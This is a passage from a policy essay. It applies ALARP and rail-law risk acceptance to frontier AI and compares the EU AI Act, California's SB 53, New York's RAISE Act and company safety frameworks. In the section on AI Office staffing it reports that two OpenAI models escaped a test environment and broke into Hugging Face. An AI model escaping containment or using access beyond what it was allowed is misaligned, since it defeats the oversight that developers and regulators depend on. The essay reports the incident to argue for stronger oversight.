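The safeguard is clearly worth its cost in the first two rows and clearly not in the last. The regulator's choice between a factor of three and a factor of ten matters only in the third. Using the 2024 value of a life instead of £2 million would change every result by less than a quarter, whereas the highest and lowest estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a million. Reasonable people hold views across much of this range, and neither tests nor incident records can show who is right. In practice, they would also disagree about how much of the risk the safeguard removes.

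British Rail had a much easier task because it could count how often drivers passed red signals and see what happened when they did. Its estimate of the lives that automatic train protection (ATP) would save might have been wrong by a factor of two or three, but a margin for gross disproportion can cover an error of that size.

Whether the safeguard is required might then depend on the burden of proof. Under *Edwards*, the developer would have to prove that the safeguard was not worth its cost. In this example, that would mean showing that the extinction risk was below about 1 in 16 million, even with a factor of ten. Few developers could show this, so a strict court would require almost every safeguard that might help. A regulator that accepted the developer's own best estimate might require very few.

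The price of a life is also uncertain. The British figure is based on what people in a fairly rich country would pay to avoid small transport risks. The American analysis of train protection used $6 million per life, which would make the 8,000 lives worth $48 billion. Many people elsewhere could not afford £2 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, but it would be hard to defend a rule that gave their lives less weight because they were poor.

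### The costs of delay

Many AI safeguards take time as well as money. Lord Asquith counted time as part of the sacrifice needed to avert a risk, so that sacrifice should include the benefits people lose while they wait for a safer model.

Suppose that a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year, and that one more month of testing would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. The month of delay would lose about 8,300 lives, slightly more than the 8,000 that the testing would save in expectation. Both figures are guesses, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to exaggerate the medical benefit. Some of that benefit may arrive anyway, through other models or ordinary research.

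With a gross disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to accept the testing even if the delay led to 80,000 deaths. A regulator can reasonably make a company spend £10 to prevent £1 worth of harm to other people, but losing ten patients to save one statistical life is much harder to justify. The regulator could avoid this result by applying the factor only to the developer's money and comparing lives with lives one for one.

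A safeguard can also move risk elsewhere. If a developer's filters annoy users into switching to a less careful competitor, some of the safety benefit is lost. Evans discusses a similar worry about train protection, that higher fares to pay for it would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. A study he co-wrote found that the effect on overall safety would be small. That result may not hold for AI, since switching chatbots takes a few minutes and often costs nothing.

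### Who pays and who is at risk

The developer pays for its safeguards, at least at first, but nearly all the people they protect are outside the company. If it employs 10,000 people, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 0.01 statistical lives among its staff, a benefit of £20,000. A purely selfish company would not spend £1 billion on that reduction, even though the benefit to the world is £16 billion.

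Mines and railways have a milder version of the same problem. The Coal Board would have paid for the roof supports, but the miners who walked under the roof bore the risk. The cost of TPWS probably fell mainly on taxpayers, many of whom seldom take a train. The British duty partly corrects for this, because a railway company has to count the reduction in risk to passengers, workers and the public as well as its own losses.

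A national law on AI might count too few people. A British regulator that considered only the country's roughly 70 million residents would value the same safeguard at £140 million, less than 1% of its value to the world. The £1 billion cost would then be about seven times the benefit, so the developer could argue that it was grossly disproportionate. Each country could separately reach this conclusion even though the safeguard was well worth its cost to all of them together.

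### The case for ALARP in AI

Feakins and colleagues propose ALARP for frontier AI models, and *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommends it for the Act's "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's draft would have required providers to reduce risks from these systems "as far as possible". The paper argues that, under this wording, a vague idea of the state of the art would determine how much risk society bears, and it calls for an open judgement about costs, benefits and what is reasonable. It presents ALARP as a possible compromise between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's.

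Another advantage is that ALARP requires improvement even after a system has met a limit. Koessler and colleagues note that this requirement may keep companies reducing risk. A developer whose model scores just below a capability threshold has no duty under that threshold to do more, but ALARP would still require it to add a cheap filter if the filter was worth its cost.

People who disagree about how likely extinction is can still agree on cheap measures. Someone who puts the risk in the table at one in a billion should still support a safeguard that costs £1 million and removes a tenth of that risk, since the reduction is worth £1.6 million. The regulator can therefore require such measures even if people disagree on the acceptance threshold. It can also ask developers which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, since their answers are easier to check than a probability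 of extinction.

AI developers have little established good practice for the worst risks, so they would often have to rely on the cost-benefit calculation that British railways reserve for unusual cases.

### The need for an upper limit

ALARP by itself can also justify a very high risk. A developer might have adopted every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate and still have a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction. The obvious remaining measure, not releasing the model, would save 8 million statistical lives, worth £16 trillion. If the developer believed that the model would bring the world £200 trillion in benefits, the cost of holding it back would be 12.5 times the value of the lives. This exceeds even a disproportion factor of ten, so the developer could release the model.

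The top band in the British scheme is meant to prevent this. If the danger fell within one year, everyone in the world would face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, ten times HSE's limit for the public, and no benefit could justify it. AI has no such band. Developers set the total risk they tolerate only implicitly, by choosing their safeguards, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out. Adopting ALARP without an upper limit would make this practice sound more respectable without changing it.

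HSE's figure of 1 in 10,000 a year would be a poor upper limit for extinction risk, because it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths annually. It is ten times looser than MEM, the German limit based on natural death rates. A regulator would probably want a much stricter limit. But it would not have to find the exact level at which the risk becomes fully acceptable, because developers below the limit would still have to reduce the risk wherever the cost was reasonable.

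## Who sets the limit and who checks the argument

A regulator that sets an upper limit on AI risk still has to find out whether a developer is below it, and the developer has most of the evidence. Railways have a similar problem, because the companies that build and install a new signalling system know it best. European rail law lets the proposer assess the risk, but the proposer has to take its acceptance criteria from elsewhere and let an independent assessor check its work.

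### The division of roles in rail law

The proposer chooses a risk acceptance principle for each hazard and agrees with its suppliers and other companies on who will meet each safety requirement. At the end, it signs the declaration that it has controlled all the identified risks.

The assessment body judges whether the proposer has applied the method properly and whether the results are sound. It studies the change, examines how the proposer manages safety and quality, and checks that the proposer worked that way during design and construction. The European Commission requires the body to be independent and to understand both risk analysis and the parts of the railway that will change. A national body confirms these qualifications and can later withdraw its approval. The assessment body may report that the proposer has misapplied a code of practice, but it may not insist on an explicit risk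 estimate merely because it would have preferred one.

Under point 2.5.2 of Annex I, a proposer that estimates a risk explicitly must judge it by criteria that come from or are based on EU law or notified national rules. If a company calculates that a signalling fault that could directly cause a major collision will occur at a rate of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, it cannot accept that rate just because its managers are comfortable with it, since the design target for such faults is ten times stricter.

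The proposer does not set the level of risk under the other two principles either. Under a code of practice, a committee of experts has decided how much risk may remain, and a reference system must be one that would still qualify for approval. But the proposer has some room for interpretation, especially where the legal requirement contains no number.

Some changes, such as a new type of train, also need authorisation from the national safety authority. The authority has to accept the proposer's declaration, and may demand further checks or analyses only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This rule prevents it from delaying a train by repeating work that an assessor has already checked. But it also prevents the authority from demanding further analysis when it only suspects a gap, even if that analysis might reveal such a risk.

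An accepted assessment can also count in other countries. An Italian assessor must accept an Austrian assessor's approval of a door control system if the system will have the same functions, operating conditions and environment in Italy, and if the Austrian assessment used equivalent risk acceptance criteria. If the Italian trains stop at curved platforms and the Austrian ones do not, the proposer cannot simply reuse the Austrian report.

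### Weak points in the independent check

The proposer usually appoints its own assessor, so an assessor that wants more work from it has a reason to be lenient. A company could also talk to several assessors before appointing one. If each of three independently had a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would miss it would be about 49%, though the company would still have to guess which one.

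The Office of Rail and Road confirms that a proposer's in-house team can act as assessor if it meets the legal criteria. Such a team knows the company's equipment well, but its employer wants the project finished.

The assessor also has no veto, because Article 15 of the Regulation lets the proposer decide whether and how to act on the assessor's conclusions, as long as it justifies and documents any disagreement. A company would still be unwise to ignore a serious warning, because after an accident, investigators and courts could read its reasons for doing so. This deterrent would be weaker for an AI catastrophe, which might be hard to trace to one developer or cause more harm than any company could compensate for.

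The check still has some value despite these weaknesses. Jovicic found that some companies avoid it partly because they fear exposing internal problems. They would have less to fear if assessors approved everything. National safety authorities also supervise how companies use the method over time, so a company that regularly overruled its assessors would risk attracting their attention.

### Who decides on frontier AI in late 2026

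The table shows who has these roles for frontier AI models in early December 2026.

| Rules | In force | Who writes the acceptance criteria | Who sees the safety argument | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The developer | The AI Office; the public sees summaries at most | The developer or the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer | The public, as far as the developer publishes it | The developer |
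| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The developer | The public, as far as the developer publishes it, and state reviewers | The developer |
| Company frameworks | Voluntary | The developer | Whomever the company chooses | The company's leaders or board |

The EU has the strongest powers. The Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also demand documents, order corrective measures and make a developer withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But a developer does not need permission to release a model, so the Commission would have to act on its own initiative to stop one. Measure 4.1 of the EU Code sets no fixed limit that the Commission could cite.

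It would also need enough people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. That month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

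California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of it. The state therefore enforces the limits each company writes for itself, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A violation is much easier to establish if a developer promised to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% than if it promised "appropriate" safeguards. The fine is also small for a large company. A developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million in the EU, but only $1 million per violation in California.

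The law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener thinks the governor was wrong to veto a broader bill, SB 1047, and sign this narrower one. The state's attorney general is investigating the incident anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

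New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must register with a new state office and publish a safety framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is similar to California's and also sets no maximum probability.

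New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see these reports. Loss of control over a model is one such incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count under that heading. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the New York law, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

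New York is also founding a university research centre that will evaluate advanced models and help the state office review the frameworks, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. The centre's staff could ask a developer why it considers a risk acceptable, but the law gives them no limit by which to judge the answer.

None of the best-known official actions so far has rejected a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. On 24 August the AI Office asked developers for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, and California's subpoena is part of an investigation into an incident. Either could lead to a rejection later. An authority may also have objected to a release in private, and the public might not know.

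California has passed two laws on independent checking and may go further. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, similar to how countries approve rail assessors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents a state report's recommendations from November that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, that independent testing be compulsory, and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not law. Neither is a bill for AI "speed limits" that the attorney general and a state senator have introduced, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

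### How much risk the companies say they accept

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully and firmly it describes the practice. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve considerably by adopting practices their competitors already describe.

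The companies did especially badly at stating how much risk they tolerate. Meta scored highest on this with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For misuse, xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the twelve companies states what probability of such harm it would accept.

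The companies also mostly failed to explain how they set their tolerance. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input.

Companies can also change their limits when it suits them. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which its model Grok 4 later exceeded on tests of cyberattack skills. The final version, from August 2025, omitted them. Whatever xAI's reason was, a railway company could not remove a design target from EU law.

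Outside checks are also weaker than in rail. The Emirati company G42 promised annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A rail assessor also judges the results. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders. They can decide without it, but a board committee can reverse their decision.

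The study assesses documents, so a careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking is also out of date, because it scores Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The finding about probabilities is more reliable, because checking whether a document contains one takes little judgement, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 thresholds still lack them.

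The different definitions of harm would also hinder mutual recognition. A safety case that satisfied OpenAI's definition might leave out an attack that killed 500 people, even though the attack would count under xAI's. A regulator could not treat the two companies' criteria as equivalent, even if their models were identical and people used them in the same way.

### Critics and developers

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks from early 2025 or before. They too found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or planned to estimate the risk that remained. They want developers to publish such estimates, including a figure for dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop when the risk exceeds the expected benefits. They point out that NASA often publishes both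 its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

They suspect that developers avoid giving numbers because an honest estimate would show that continuing is reckless. Developers do have this motive, but the lack of numbers is not evidence of it, because sincere developers would also struggle to estimate the risk. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful, because other people can then criticise it. This seems right for the limit itself, since a company can say what probability of catastrophe would be too high without knowing the actual probability.

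Some developers justify their silence by citing the state of the science. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models as exploratory and therefore attaches no acceptance criteria to them. Cohere leaves out the risk of models acting autonomously because it considers the methods used to study that risk too limited. Cohere may be right about the studies, but poor evidence about a risk does not show that the risk is small.

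Developers seem readier to disclose information than to let outsiders stop them. According to 張, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then supported it a month after the governor signed it. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, their representatives could not say clearly how large the risk of catastrophe was and would not commit to automatically holding back a model that failed independent safety tests. OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide capability limits goes further than disclosure but leaves open who would enforce the limits.

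### Who should decide

The usual argument for leaving the decision to developers is that nobody else knows enough. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure gives governments evidence for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

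This is a good argument for letting developers estimate the risk and choose the safeguards, but not for letting them decide how much risk other people must bear. An engineer who can calculate how often a signal fails has no special insight into how many deaths society should accept, and rail law does not leave that decision to the engineer's company.

Expertise also moves between companies and governments. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's emergency services office. A government can hire people who understand frontier models, but it has to compete with the salaries AI developers pay.

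Letting each developer set its own limit also protects the public poorly, because the least cautious developer largely determines the total risk. Suppose four developers each accept a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe per year and a fifth accepts 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000 per year. If the first four made their limits ten times stricter, the total would fall by less than half a percent.

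A government can impose the same limit on all developers, and voters can hold it responsible. But it may want its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, and people abroad would share the risk without having a vote. After setting a limit, it also still needs staff who can judge whether a developer's argument is sound.

A regulator could also convene a public panel of 100 people chosen at random, let them question experts over several weekends, and ask them how much risk they would accept and for what benefits. Many of the hardest questions about a limit are about values, such as whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and an AI developer has no more authority on these than anyone else. The panel's members would also not profit from a release, unlike the developer's shareholders.

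The panel's answers could depend heavily on how the regulator put the question. A panel might accept a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of extinction but reject 80,000 expected deaths a year, although these amount to the same risk. The regulator would have to present the risk in several ways and see whether the panel's answer stayed the same. It would also have to decide whom to invite, because a panel drawn only from the United States would speak for a small minority of the people at risk. A panel of 100 that reflected the world's population would include about four Americans. No panel could check whether a particular model met the limit, so the regulator would still need independent assessors.

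A government that is not ready to choose a limit could begin by requiring each developer to publish the yearly probability of catastrophe it considers acceptable, using a common definition of the harm. Publishing the figures would not in itself make any model safer, but if one company accepted a risk a thousand times larger than its competitors did, the public could ask it why.
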